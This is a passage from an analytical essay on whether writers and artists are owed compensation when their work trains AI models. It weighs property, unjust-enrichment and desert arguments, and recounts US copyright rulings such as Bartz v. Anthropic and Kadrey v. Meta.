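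The objection is weaker against a claim over a written page than against a claim over land. The farmer fenced a field that already existed, whereas the engineer created the leap-year answer. The engineer added nearly all of the answer's value, because its raw materials were just the English language and some facts about calendars, and the engineer doesn't claim either of those.

Nozick's objection is much stronger against a writer who claims part of the *model*. A 300-word answer is one part in 33 billion of a ten-trillion-word dataset, like a can of juice in about 4,400 Olympic swimming pools. But in Nozick's example, the owner pours out the juice. If a stranger takes the can and empties it into a pool, the owner doesn't get the pool but can fairly ask for the price of the can. So if Locke's argument works here, it supports a claim for the text the developer took, which may be worth much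 less than a share of the model.

### What a developer takes

The owner of the can has lost the juice, while the engineer's answer is still on the forum. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, tries to explain how there can be a theft when the original stays where it was. Artists who protest against image generators often call training a heist, which Goetze says can't be literally true because nobody has removed any pictures. Plagiarism doesn't fit well either. Image models do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but not often, and the artists object to the use of every picture. Goetze calls the wrong "labour theft" and argues for it along these lines:

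1. Artists own their creative labour, and so own the works they make with it.
2. Using what someone owns without their consent is theft, unless an accepted norm of sharing allows it.
3. Developers trained on artists' works without consent, and no such norm allowed it.
4. So the training was theft.

Some readers of Locke think labour earns property because it is unpleasant, which would weaken the claims of people who enjoy drawing. Goetze replies that people own the work they enjoy too, and that much creative work is tedious anyway.

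Goetze compares the developer to a thief who bakes a cake with a farmer's grain. The work of baking doesn't give the thief a right to the cake. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the farmer loses the grain while the artist still has the pictures. The developer does take the artist's say over how other people use the work, and perhaps a fee the artist could have charged for permission. Goetze accepts this and argues that theft is wrong because it ignores the owner's consent, whether or not the owner loses anything.

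This makes the norms of sharing very important. Artists study and imitate one another without asking, so Goetze needs a norm that permits this but excludes training AI models on their work. As evidence, Goetze says that artists post pictures partly to inspire others, and that until recently most didn't know developers were collecting the pictures. Goetze compares these artists to people who post personal details on Facebook for their friends and later find that the company uses those details to target advertisements.

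That is plausible for illustrators but weaker for the retired engineer, because people who answer programming questions usually expect readers to use the answers at work. It also gets weaker over time, since anyone who posts a picture today has probably heard of AI training. But people can know about a practice without accepting it.

Goetze also argues that image generators are unfair because they work so fast and on such a scale that they take opportunities from artists who were already badly off, while large companies get the benefits. Goetze thinks royalties wouldn't fix this. But a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could put just as many artists out of work, so this argument doesn't show that anyone stole anything.

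### The complaint about free-riding

Shoemaker (2024) accepts that artists are losing out but denies that anything like theft is the cause. On this view, artists have the same complaint weavers had about power looms. It may be a good complaint, but copyright was never meant to deal with it.

Unlike the power loom, which didn't need the weavers' cloth as an input, an image generator needs artists' pictures. Shoemaker treats this as a separate complaint, about free-riding, and illustrates it with an imaginary artist called David Davidson, who has spent years building a style and an audience. The image generator Midjourney was trained on Davidson's pictures and now offers similar ones. If people are entitled to the value that others get from their work, and Midjourney got value from Davidson's, then Midjourney owes Davidson money.

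Shoemaker rejects the first premise. A right to charge for every valuable use would be much more like a patent than a copyright. Copyright comes automatically with any original work and mainly restricts copying, while a patent also restricts *using* an invention and is much harder to get. According to Shoemaker, only 55.8% of US patent applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. If every picture carried a patent-like right, painters would need licences from everyone who had influenced them, and struggling artists would probably pay the big media companies more than they got back.

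This is a convincing objection to the general principle, because free-riding is common and mostly harmless. A bar near a stadium, for example, fills up after every match without owing the football club anything.

Shoemaker is less convincing about a narrower right that would cover only AI training. The paper calls such a right ad hoc because human artists also use earlier art without paying for it. But a rule can reasonably treat two similar activities differently if their effects differ. A village might let anyone pick mushrooms in its woods but ban machines that strip the woods bare. Shoemaker suggests such a difference by comparing AI pictures to an invasive plant. Human artists add to the common stock of art as well as taking from it, and each can do only so much work, whereas a generator may leave them too little to live on.

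But that is a reason to protect artists as a group, for example through the public arts funding Shoemaker recommends. It doesn't show that Midjourney owes anything to Davidson in particular, just as a ban on the machines wouldn't entitle each villager to a payment for mushrooms.

### A right to keep crawlers out

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), McIntyre looks for a right that would stop developers but not human learners. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), Bozenhard's published reply, sets out McIntyre's two arguments.

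The first supposes that creators do have a patent-like right over the use of their work. When a person learns from the work, that person's freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right. A model has no freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the right when a developer trains on the work. McIntyre ends up doubting that creators have such a broad right. Another difficulty is that the people who build and use models have freedom of thought, and a ban on training would limit how they can study pages they are allowed to read.

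McIntyre prefers the second argument, which compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery's owner may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photographs, and a website's owner may likewise let people read the pages but forbid crawlers to copy them. The argument avoids giving anyone control over learning in general.

However, the gallery argument gives the right to the gallery's owner rather than to the creators. McIntyre replies that creators can sometimes negotiate with the sites that show their work. Bozenhard thinks this is realistic only for a few famous creators, and points out that Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, with no practical way to opt out in many countries. An illustrator who leaves Instagram in protest also loses the audience there. The gallery argument also implies that Reddit did not wrong its users when it sold access to their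 posts. It doesn't help the novelists whose books Meta downloaded from LibGen either, because the people who run a pirate library want visitors to take copies.

Bozenhard suggests a different basis, "inspirational responsibility". Readers can praise James Joyce for how he used the *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and they can blame a plagiarist, but they can't hold a model responsible for how it uses other people's work.

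This difference between people and models is real, but it may not be the one that matters to artists. Suppose a company hired a thousand painters to study Davidson's pictures and flood the market with imitations. Each painter could be held responsible for the imitations, but Davidson would be no better off. A developer's staff can also be held responsible for what they put in a training set. Bozenhard considers this reply but worries that it would spread responsibility over too many people. The paper leaves open what property right would follow from the idea.

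### Returning an unfair gain

Under the law of unjust enrichment, someone who gains at another person's expense may have to return the gain, even if they did nothing wrong. A creator making this kind of claim therefore doesn't have to prove theft. For example, if a bank pays $1,000 into the wrong account, the account holder normally has to give it back, even though they didn't steal it.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) apply the doctrine to scraped data in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*. In their main example, a passing doctor treats a man who has fainted in the street. He owes her normal fee even though he never agreed to pay. They contrast this with a homeowner whose security cameras also keep burglars away from the houses next door. The neighbours owe nothing, because the homeowner knew they would benefit and installed the cameras without asking them for money, which courts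 treat as waiving payment.

The argument for creators is then:

1. Developers gained from creators' work.
2. The gain came at the creators' expense.
3. Creators didn't receive payment or waive it.
4. So developers should pay for what they received.

The first premise is easy to support. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) counts both the licence fees developers saved and the improvement in their models as enrichment.

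The second requirement, a loss to the creator, is harder to show. Li and Lee say that creators lost licence income, but this assumes that creators were entitled to charge for training, which is part of what they need to prove. Their argument also doesn't help the engineer, since nobody would have drawn up a licence for the leap-year answer. An illustrator who has lost commissions can point to a clearer loss.

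On the third premise, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give several reasons to think creators didn't waive payment. People other than the creators put some of the works online. Publishing something for readers doesn't mean agreeing to a commercial use that may put the author out of work. And people can't sensibly waive payment for a use they couldn't have imagined.

The last reason would also support claims that should fail. Suppose someone plants a garden, and thirty years later a neighbour opens a café whose customers come for the view. The gardener couldn't have foreseen the café, but the neighbour still owes the gardener nothing.

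The doctor example has its own weakness. Alice couldn't ask Bob because he was unconscious, but developers could have asked News Corp. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that bargaining with so many creators would cost too much. That is true of forum users, but large publishers now regularly sign contracts with developers.

They would also treat professionals and amateurs differently. A doctor who helps a stranger expects a fee, while an ordinary passer-by is a volunteer. Similarly, courts could make developers pay for the work of authors and reporters and presume that most amateurs had waived payment. This would save a great deal of administration. Oddly, though, the reporter who has already earned a salary for the article would get a claim, while the retired engineer whom nobody has ever paid probably wouldn't.

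### How much is the gain?

Bob owes Alice the market price of her treatment, whether or not it works, rather than the value of his life. Similarly, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose that courts set the fee that a writer and a developer would have agreed on in a contract. Courts wouldn't need attribution scores, because the fee wouldn't depend on how much the text improved the model. The fee would also have to be low enough for the developer to keep training, since otherwise the developer wouldn't have agreed to it.

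Li and Lee would measure what the developer gained, which can be more than the creator lost. They mention two ways to do this, by the expense the developer avoided or by the money it made. They admit that tracing a gain to one dataset is extraordinarily hard.

The table applies different measures to a 70,000-word book and to the engineer's 300-word answer. The third row assumes that a tenth of Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026 should go to data, and divides that share equally among ten trillion words.

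| Measure | Book | Forum answer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee, at HarperCollins's rate per word | $5,000 | $21 |
| Typing time, at Kandpal and Raffel's rates | $150 | $0.64 |
| Equal share of a tenth of one quarter's profit | $1.75 | under 1 cent |
| Gain from adding this text last | close to 0 | close to 0 |

A share of the profit comes to far less than a fee here. Even after twenty such quarters, the book's share would total only $35. The $5,000 is a poor guide to what a court should award for an ordinary page, because no developer could have agreed to pay that rate for all its text. Alice's fee pays for work she did for Bob, but the engineer was working for other programmers, so it isn't obvious whether the developer received two hours of work or just permission to use a finished page.

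None of these payments would let creators refuse the use of their work. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan regard this as an advantage because a few refusals couldn't block a model. Goetze thinks the wrong lies in the lack of consent, so on this view paying creators afterward wouldn't correct it.

In the United States, such claims can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. Li and Lee report that courts often dismiss them for this reason, while English law lets a claimant bring both kinds of claim. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that collecting the dataset involves copying but training does not. That may help in court, but it also makes training look more like reading, and people don't usually owe an author for having read something.

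### People who learn for free

Kandpal and Raffel want developers to pay writers, but they give a good example of the case against it. A programmer reads a free blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make their company's software much faster, and gets a promotion and a raise. The programmer doesn't owe the blogger any of the money. Opponents of payment can argue that a developer whose model learns from the same post doesn't owe the blogger anything either.

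Perault (2026) defends a similar view in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault argues that people who can lawfully access information should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it, and warns that restrictions would hurt startups and concentrate the market. The firm has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Kandpal and Raffel also mention the worry that only the richest companies could afford to pay for everything.

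The example applies only to texts that the author or publisher gives away. A student who steals a textbook and becomes a surgeon owes the bookshop the price of the book, but not a share of their salary. By the same reasoning, Meta would owe at least the price of a copy for each book it took from LibGen.

Even for free texts, some of the reasons the programmer owes nothing don't apply to a developer. The blogger wrote the post for people like the programmer. People can't easily choose what to remember, and charging them for using what is in their heads would be oppressive, but a company can choose what to train on. Readers also tend to give something back, by recommending the blog or answering someone else's question, whereas a chatbot's users may never learn that the blog exists.

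The comparison shows that profiting from what someone else wrote isn't enough to create a debt, so a creator who claims one has to point to some further difference. It doesn't prove that developers owe nothing.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training, partly because AI systems can process so much material. But that scale strengthens the collective claim of all writers more than any one writer's claim. Suppose the programmer's raise is $10,000 a year, all of it due to a 2,000-word post. At the profit share in the table, the same post would be worth about five cents a quarter to an AI developer. If large gains created debts, the blogger would have a stronger claim against the programmer than against the developer.

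Scale matters more because it can reduce the blogger's other rewards. If a million people ask a chatbot about Rust instead of visiting the blog, the blogger loses the readers, advertising income and job offers that made writing for free worthwhile.

**Copying.** Shoemaker imagines a visitor to the Louvre who takes detailed notes on the sculptures' heights, materials and curves, then sells the notes to a sculptor. The notes contain no copies of the sculptures, and Shoemaker thinks a trained model likewise contains no copies of the works it was trained on. The comparison leaves out the fact that developers download the pictures first, but a web browser also downloads a picture to display it, and an illustrator would hardly feel better if the training software had deleted each picture after using it once. Copying matters a lot to whether a developer broke the law. It also matters morally when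 the model reproduces a work so closely that users no longer need to get it from the author.

**Competition with the author.** The programmer would owe the blogger nothing even after winning a job that the blogger wanted. Neither competing with someone nor learning from them is wrong in itself. Doing both can look worse when a product uses one person's work to take that person's customers. Stable Diffusion users found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their prompts produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and other artists say that interest in their commissioned work then fell, according to Goetze. The developer eventually disabled the feature for Rutkowski's name after he objected publicly.

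The evidence of lost work comes from the artists themselves, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But Rutkowski's claim is much stronger than the average creator's, because users were asking for his work by name. Unlike the retired engineer, he also had customers to lose. The comparison with humans doesn't clearly favour the developer here either, since artists also criticise people who copy a colleague's style too closely.

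**Consent and open licences.** Kandpal and Raffel suggest that developers have less of a duty to pay for work that its authors released into the public domain or under a permissive licence. Someone who chose such a licence in 2015 probably wasn't thinking about language models, but the purpose of a broad permission is to cover uses nobody has thought of yet. Many of these licences still require credit. If a chatbot repeats the engineer's explanation without naming the engineer, the engineer may have a fair complaint about the lack of credit, but not about going unpaid.

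Other authors have refused. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry statements forbidding AI training. The statements probably have no legal force, but they mean nobody can claim that these authors agreed by staying silent. The low marginal value of a single book helps these authors, because a developer has little excuse for ignoring their wishes if leaving one novel out would make no detectable difference to the model.

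Most web pages include neither a licence nor a refusal. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers are supposed to check. If the owner makes no request, crawling is treated as permitted. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore these requests. Even a crawler that obeys them follows the wishes of the site's owner, who may not be the writer. Kandpal and Raffel would like more research on asking writers first, but that is hard because most pages don't name their authors in a form that software can read.

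## Desert and the shared inheritance of knowledge

Claims based on property or unjust enrichment depend on what the developer took. A writer could make the simpler claim that the model is useful partly because of their work, so they deserve part of what it earns. Desert is what a person deserves because of what they did, and it doesn't require ownership. Someone who helps push a stranger's car out of a ditch doesn't own any of the car, but most people would say the helper deserves thanks, and perhaps a small reward.

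### The case for paying people what they add

Clark's theory that competition pays each input what its last unit adds was also a reply to an accusation. Critics said that employers regularly robbed workers of what they produced. Clark wrote that if this were proved, "every right-minded man should become a socialist". The reply has three steps:

1. People should get what they create.
2. Under free competition, people's pay tends to equal what they create.
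3. So free competition tends to give people what they should get.

Clark set out to prove the second step. He says that whether the first is just "in the highest sense" is a question of pure ethics, outside his inquiry. Some socialists preferred to pay people according to need. Fiorito and Vatiero point out in *On John Bates Clark* that Clark never explicitly called productivity an adequate standard of justice, although many passages read as if he did.

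In *Defending the One Percent*, the economist Gregory Mankiw (2013) defends the first step. He imagines a society in which everyone is equally well off, until someone like J. K. Rowling creates a product that millions of people want. Suppose a million readers each pay $20 for a book worth $30 to them. Each reader is $10 better off, the author and publisher take in $20 million before costs, and nobody has lost anything. Mankiw thinks people should be paid in line with their contributions, and that it would therefore be unjust to take most of the author's money just to make incomes more equal. The argument doesn't justify every fortune. Mankiw contrasts Steve Jobs, who got rich from products people wanted, with a Wall Street executive who profits from a bailout.

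The growth economist Robert Solow objected that people don't deserve the part of their income that comes from luck. In a letter quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, he says that being born clever or tall may raise the market value of what someone adds, but not what they deserve. This is a fair point about large incomes, but it is hard to say how far it extends. The ability to work hard may also be partly luck, and if luck cancels desert completely, nobody deserves anything.

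Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, asks how anyone could convert a contribution into a sum of money. In 2009 the average American in the top 1% made about $1.2 million, roughly 18 times a registered nurse's pay. Baumann doubts that the work was 18 times as significant as the nurse's. Measuring contribution by market value avoids the conversion, but it implies that a tutor contributes more by teaching a rich family's child than by teaching a poor family's child equally well, because the rich family can pay more.

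### Who made which part?

In his 1982 essay "Just Deserts", the economist Amartya Sen argued that people almost never produce things alone, and that when they produce something together, no part of it can be traced to any one of them. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprints the main passages.

Suppose two movers carry a piano upstairs for $100, and neither could lift it alone. If either stays home, the pair earns nothing, so each has a marginal product of $100. Marginal product helps a company decide whom to hire: it shouldn't send a third mover, for example, because a third would add nothing. But marginal product doesn't show how much of the job each mover did. Sen describes the belief that it does as a fiction that is "more convenient for some than for others".

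Pay can also differ when it is clear who did the work. Sen gives the example of an Indian barber whose haircuts are at least as good as a British barber's but who earns much less, in large part because his customers can afford less.

Sen was criticising the development economist P. T. Bauer, who replied in The New York Review of Books. Bauer said he had never claimed that people get their just deserts, only that they normally earn their incomes and don't extract them from others. He also complained that Sen gave no standard of his own for dividing what people produce together. That complaint is reasonable, because Sen's argument removes one reason for unequal pay but doesn't show that the movers should get $50 each.

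### Paying for the difference a person makes

A defender of Clark can drop the word "created" and say instead that people deserve pay for the *difference* they make. The philosopher Evan Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, thinks this claim survives Sen's objection. Suppose a workshop makes 20 chairs a day and would make 17 if one worker left. There may be no three chairs that this worker built, but the difference of three can still measure how important the worker is to the result.

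Behrle accepts that much but argues that the difference is mostly due to other people. In his example, a hundred workers build a magic house that multiplies any wheat inside it by a hundred. Each brings a little of the mud and thatch, and the house would have been built even if any one of them had stayed away. Ninety-nine then bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last, a better farmer, brings ten. The house turns their 109 bushels into 10,900.

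Without the better farmer's wheat, the group would have 1,000 bushels fewer. Without any other worker's wheat, it would have 100 fewer. These marginal products add up to exactly 10,900, so nothing appears to be missing, yet nobody has received any credit for building the house. Without the house, the better farmer would have had ten bushels, so the house accounts for 990 of the 1,000. Behrle therefore gives roughly half the credit for each marginal product to the builders as a group. If they share that half equally, the result is:

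| | Each of the 99 | Better farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat brought | 1 bushel | 10 bushels |
| Marginal product | 100 bushels | 1,000 bushels |
| Pay if half the credit goes to the builders | 104.5 bushels | 554.5 bushels |

The better farmer now gets about five times as much as each of the others, instead of ten times. Splitting the credit in half is only one possible rule, but any rule that gives the builders some credit narrows the gap.

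Behrle thinks real economies work in much the same way. A television is worthless without electricity, shops, lorries and programmes to watch. An economy can easily spare one road mender, just as a household can spare one litre of water, but most businesses would stop if all the road menders quit. Adding up what each of them contributes individually therefore leaves a large remainder of value unaccounted for. Behrle would let society divide that remainder equally, since no one's individual contribution gives them a better claim to it than anyone else has.

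This is a strong argument against the idea that a very high income simply measures what one person did. It helps much less in deciding what anyone should earn, because nobody can calculate the remainder for a whole economy.

### How Simon reached 90%

The workers who built Behrle's house were alive to share the wheat, but Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist and AI pioneer, was interested in what earlier generations had built. His short 2000 essay *UBI and Flat Tax* estimates that social capital produces at least about 90% of income in rich countries such as the United States. By social capital he mainly means stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of organising and governing, but he also counts family connections and other privileged relationships.

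Simon starts from the enormous difference in average income between the richest and poorest countries. Laziness doesn't explain much of it, he says, and neither do land and coal alone. He doesn't show a calculation, but the comparison amounts to this:

share due to social capital = 1 − (income in a poor country ÷ income in a rich country)

If the average income is $4,000 in one country and $40,000 in another, the share is 90%. Simon says this could justify a flat income tax of 90% to return the money to its "real owners", the members of society. He thought 70% would pay for all US government programmes and give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, three times the 10% that he guessed they had earned.

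The calculation credits social capital with the whole gap, although some of the gap comes from machines, natural resources, climate and peace. The result also depends on which society is used for comparison. People in a poor country have inherited a great deal too, including writing, farming and medicine. The share credited to social capital would be close to 100% if the comparison were with people who had inherited nothing, but 18% if it were with the same rich country ten years earlier, assuming growth of 2% a year.

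A bigger problem is that Simon measures what would disappear without social capital, then credits living people with only the rest. But all of the income would disappear if everyone stopped working, so the same test attributes 90% of it to social capital and 100% to living people's work, which adds up to 190%. The Shapley value would give 45% to social capital and 55% to work. Simon's comparison is good evidence that people in rich countries depend heavily on things they didn't make, but not that they earned only a tenth of their income.

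### The inheritance in *Unjust Deserts*

In *Unjust Deserts*, Alperovitz and Daly (2008) also put society's collective inheritance at up to 90%, but they base the figure on history. Daly reports in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from the book, that output per hour in the United States has risen an estimated fifteenfold since 1870. It rose because people know more, not because they work fifteen times as hard or are fifteen times as intelligent, and most of that knowledge came to them through no effort of their own. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that its benefits should be shared much more broadly.

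The excerpt cites two economists for figures of nearly 90%. Solow found that technical change, in the broadest sense, explained nearly 90% of the *growth* in American productivity between 1909 and 1949, not a share of income. If output per hour doubles from 100 to 200, and technical change accounts for 90 of the extra 100, it accounts for 45% of the final output. Solow's figure also includes any growth that labour and capital didn't explain. People working in 1949 had made some of the advances themselves, so they hadn't inherited all of them.

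William Baumol's figure fits the argument better. He attributed nearly 90% of *current* GDP to innovation since 1870, and thought even this understated the effect of the past because it left out earlier inventions such as the steam engine. But his figure has the same problem as Simon's, because innovations produce nothing unless somebody uses them.

The argument would hold even if the share were 45% rather than 90%, because a very large part of modern income would still depend on knowledge that nobody alive produced.

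### Can the argument survive its objections?

**Everyone had the same inheritance.** Rowling's rivals could read the same novels she did, but they didn't write *Harry Potter*. Shared knowledge can't explain why one person succeeded and another failed, so it may seem irrelevant to what the successful person deserves.

Part of the reply is that access isn't equal, since, as Simon points out, family and social connections give some people a much better chance to use what society knows. The better reply is that even when everyone has equal access to an inheritance, it can make a difference in talent worth far more. In Behrle's example, the house increases the better farmer's lead over each of the others from nine bushels to 900. Skill explains why that farmer is ahead, but most of the lead is due to the house. So the objection supports a claim to earn more than other people, but not a claim to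 the full amount.

The total value of roads and other public infrastructure is surely very high, but Mankiw similarly says that it should be valued at the margin like other inputs, and that rich people already pay a lot of tax towards it. Valuing infrastructure at the margin is open to Sen's objection. The value of one more road helps a government decide whether to build it, but doesn't settle who has a claim to what all the existing roads make possible.

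The philosopher David Alm has argued that living workers deserve only a fraction of output, because they made only a fraction of the contributions that past and present workers made together. Behrle disagrees, arguing that another person's contribution reduces what I deserve only if that person also has a claim to the output, and that dead people have none. If a grandmother planted an apple tree before she died and her grandson picks the apples, her work doesn't reduce the share he deserves.

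This defeats the inheritance argument if the argument is a demand for back pay. *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* gives it a better basis. Simon's essay was a comment on Van Parijs's proposal for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Van Parijs says belonging to a community can entitle people to this payment, whether or not they contributed to the community or need the money. He describes tax on wages as a fee that relatively well-paid people owe for using lucky opportunities. On this view, living people are entitled to the payment in their own right, not because it was owed to the dead.

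But this also needs a moral premise, which income figures can't provide. People can agree that nobody earned a gold coin that washed up on a beach and still disagree about whether it belongs to the finder or to the whole village. Simon calls the justice of inheriting such resources a question of value, and says he personally sees no moral basis for an unlimited right to inherit them or to keep everything one acquires.

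**Writers inherited knowledge too.** The retired engineer didn't invent the calendar, the programming language or English. At HarperCollins's price per word, the leap-year answer would earn a $21 licence fee. If 90% of all income comes from social capital, about $19 of that fee belongs to society, for the same reason that most of the developer's profit does.

Writers who rely on desert can't escape this objection. They can say that they added something new, but so can the developer's researchers. Writers who rely on consent or property have a better answer. A car thief owes the owner just as much even though neither of them invented the wheel. How much the owner deserved to have in the first place is a separate question for tax policy.

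### What the public could claim from AI developers

Several recent papers apply the inheritance argument to AI. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) calls the people who built the shared stock of human work "the true source of most of the models' value". It contrasts the trillions of dollars that AI companies hope to earn with the low billions likely to flow back, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books. "Most" is hard to defend, since the models would also be worth nothing without chips. But the paper gives a good practical reason for a collective claim. Nobody can ask every author on the internet for permission the way a film producer can call Arthur Conan Doyle's estate.

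The same paper considers the reply that AI companies also give something back, including new mathematical results. It compares AI companies to fertiliser companies, whose product makes other people more productive. If people already gain a lot from cheap or free models, the public has received part of what it is owed, though company accounts don't show how much.

Some people would say that AI developers owe nothing for public knowledge because they merely benefit from it, as everyone does. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) answers that passive benefit arrives automatically, whereas developers make a huge industrial effort to use public knowledge. That effort distinguishes them from a homeowner whose neighbour's security cameras happen to keep burglars away, but it doesn't establish a debt by itself. A student who spends every day in a public library also uses public knowledge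 actively, and effort is usually a reason to think someone deserves *more* of the result.

The paper also argues that developers depend on a system that the living maintain, because many people are still adding to the knowledge that inventors use. This argument doesn't rely on what the dead contributed and avoids the problem of back pay, but it gives people who contribute a stronger claim than those who don't, so it is less clearly a claim by everybody.

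*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes access to AI instead of money. It cites the eventual expiry of patents and copyrights as evidence that knowledge ultimately belongs to the public. Public libraries let people use that knowledge whatever their income, and the paper argues that AI trained on it should be available on similar terms.

Copyright expiry also helps the developer, which weakens the library comparison. Anyone may print and sell *Pride and Prejudice* for a profit without giving free copies to people who can't afford one. Most text written for the web is also less than 35 years old, so its copyright hasn't expired. For that text, the argument has to rely on the public's future ownership or on the broader idea that knowledge belongs to everyone from the start. If knowledge does belong to everyone from the start, writers may have no right to charge developers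 for it.

It also matters which public has the claim. Simon wrote about sharing income within one country and left justice between countries aside, which is awkward because his evidence comes from comparing them. If knowledge is humanity's common inheritance, someone in Kenya has as good a claim to it as someone in California. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country that hosts or taxes a leading AI company isn't necessarily the only one with a legitimate claim to its profits, because the company may depend on workers, writers, research and natural resources in many others. A tenth of Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter of 2026, about $250 million, would come to roughly 70 cents per person in the United States or 3 cents per person worldwide.

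On this argument, the engineer would get the same 3 cents as someone who had never written a word online. Equal payments are unfair if they are meant to reward work, but they make sense if everyone is an equal heir. They also avoid the need to find out who wrote each page. The labour and property arguments instead support payments to particular people, such as an illustrator whose pictures a developer took without asking.

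A developer could owe both kinds of payment, just as a company pays both its suppliers and its taxes. But the two claims can conflict. If licence fees make models more expensive, the engineer may gain a few dollars as a writer and lose them again as a customer, while people who never wrote anything pay the higher price and receive no fees.

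## How laws and payment schemes divide the money

Any scheme that collects money for training data needs a rule for dividing it, even if nobody has settled who created the models' value. Copyright is the oldest such rule, and most lawsuits against developers rely on it.

### Copyright doesn't reward effort

In 1991 the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* that copyright protects original expression and that hard work alone, the "sweat of the brow", earns no protection. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had gathered its customers' names, towns and numbers into an alphabetical directory. The court ruled for Feist, a rival publisher whose directory had 1,309 identical listings, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

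In the United States, a copyright claim cannot be based on replacement cost, because protection does not depend on how much work something took. A list that took 5,000 hours to compile may have no protection, even though a snapshot taken in a second usually does.

The retired engineer probably owns the copyright in the wording of the leap-year answer, but not in the rule it explains. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, notes in its comments on AI training that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. A programmer who asks a chatbot about leap years mostly wants the rule, so the engineer never owned much of what makes the answer useful.

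Developers copy the wording when they collect a page, and authors sue over that copying. Developers usually defend it as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and two have dominated the AI cases: whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

### What two judges made of the books

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training AI models on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was. He called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", as quoted in Lee's (2025) testimony to a US Senate committee. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case that produced the evidence about Llama and pirated books, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found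 Meta's use so transformative that the authors could win only with decisive evidence of harm to their market, which they didn't have.

Neither judge had to work out how much the books improved a model. The authors argued that they had lost licence fees for training, but both judges refused to count this as harm. The judge in *Kadrey* reasoned that the argument is circular because it assumes that owners were entitled to charge for training. The claim of lost licence income in unjust enrichment makes the same assumption. The $5,000 that HarperCollins gets for a title is therefore evidence that a buyer exists, but under these two rulings it doesn't show that an author has a right to be paid.

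Meta warned that a ruling for authors would hold back AI. Chhabria replied, in effect, that if books were as necessary as developers claimed, developers would find a way to pay for them.

The judges disagreed about market dilution, a broader kind of harm. Suppose a novelist sells 10,000 copies a year, and competition from many cheap AI novels cuts that to 8,000, although none of them copies a sentence. Chhabria thought losses like this could defeat a fair-use defence and wrote that no earlier use had been "both as transformative and as capable of diluting the market". Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz*. Mass Law Blog, which quotes Chhabria's passage, objects that the theory has no counterpart in the statute or earlier cases. Because Meta won for lack of evidence, Chhabria's remarks on dilution don't bind other courts.

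Dilution is an awkward basis for deciding what one novelist is owed, because the harm comes from training on novels in general. A model trained without this novelist's books would probably write novels just as well, so sales would fall by the same 2,000 copies. The law professor Christopher Yoo argues that showing that training reduced demand isn't enough to settle the question, according to an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026).

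Both rulings were narrow. Each depended on the evidence in its own case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) interprets Chhabria as believing that training on protected works would generally be illegal, and quotes his explanation that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". In June 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports.

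In the autumn of 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that has since closed, had trained a search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the Third Circuit upheld the finding of infringement. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw, which made the case much easier than one about a chatbot trained on ten trillion words. The judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

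### Why $3,000 a book is not a wage

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that fair use covered Anthropic's training but not its keeping of more than seven million files downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery ever, which Cooper and colleagues trace to those downloads. The settlement covers about half a million books and pays about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees, which the author may have to share with a publisher.

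The $3,000 is compensation for piracy rather than a price for training data, though it isn't far from HarperCollins's $5,000. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup held that this was legal. Claude would have learned the same things from a scanned novel as from a pirated file, but the author's side gets $3,000 for the pirated file and nothing for the scan beyond whatever it earned when the printed copy was first sold.

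The other terms also fit piracy claims. The payment is the same for a short children's book as for a biography that took ten years to write. A book could qualify only if it was among the pirated files, whether or not Anthropic trained on it. The copyright owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published books.

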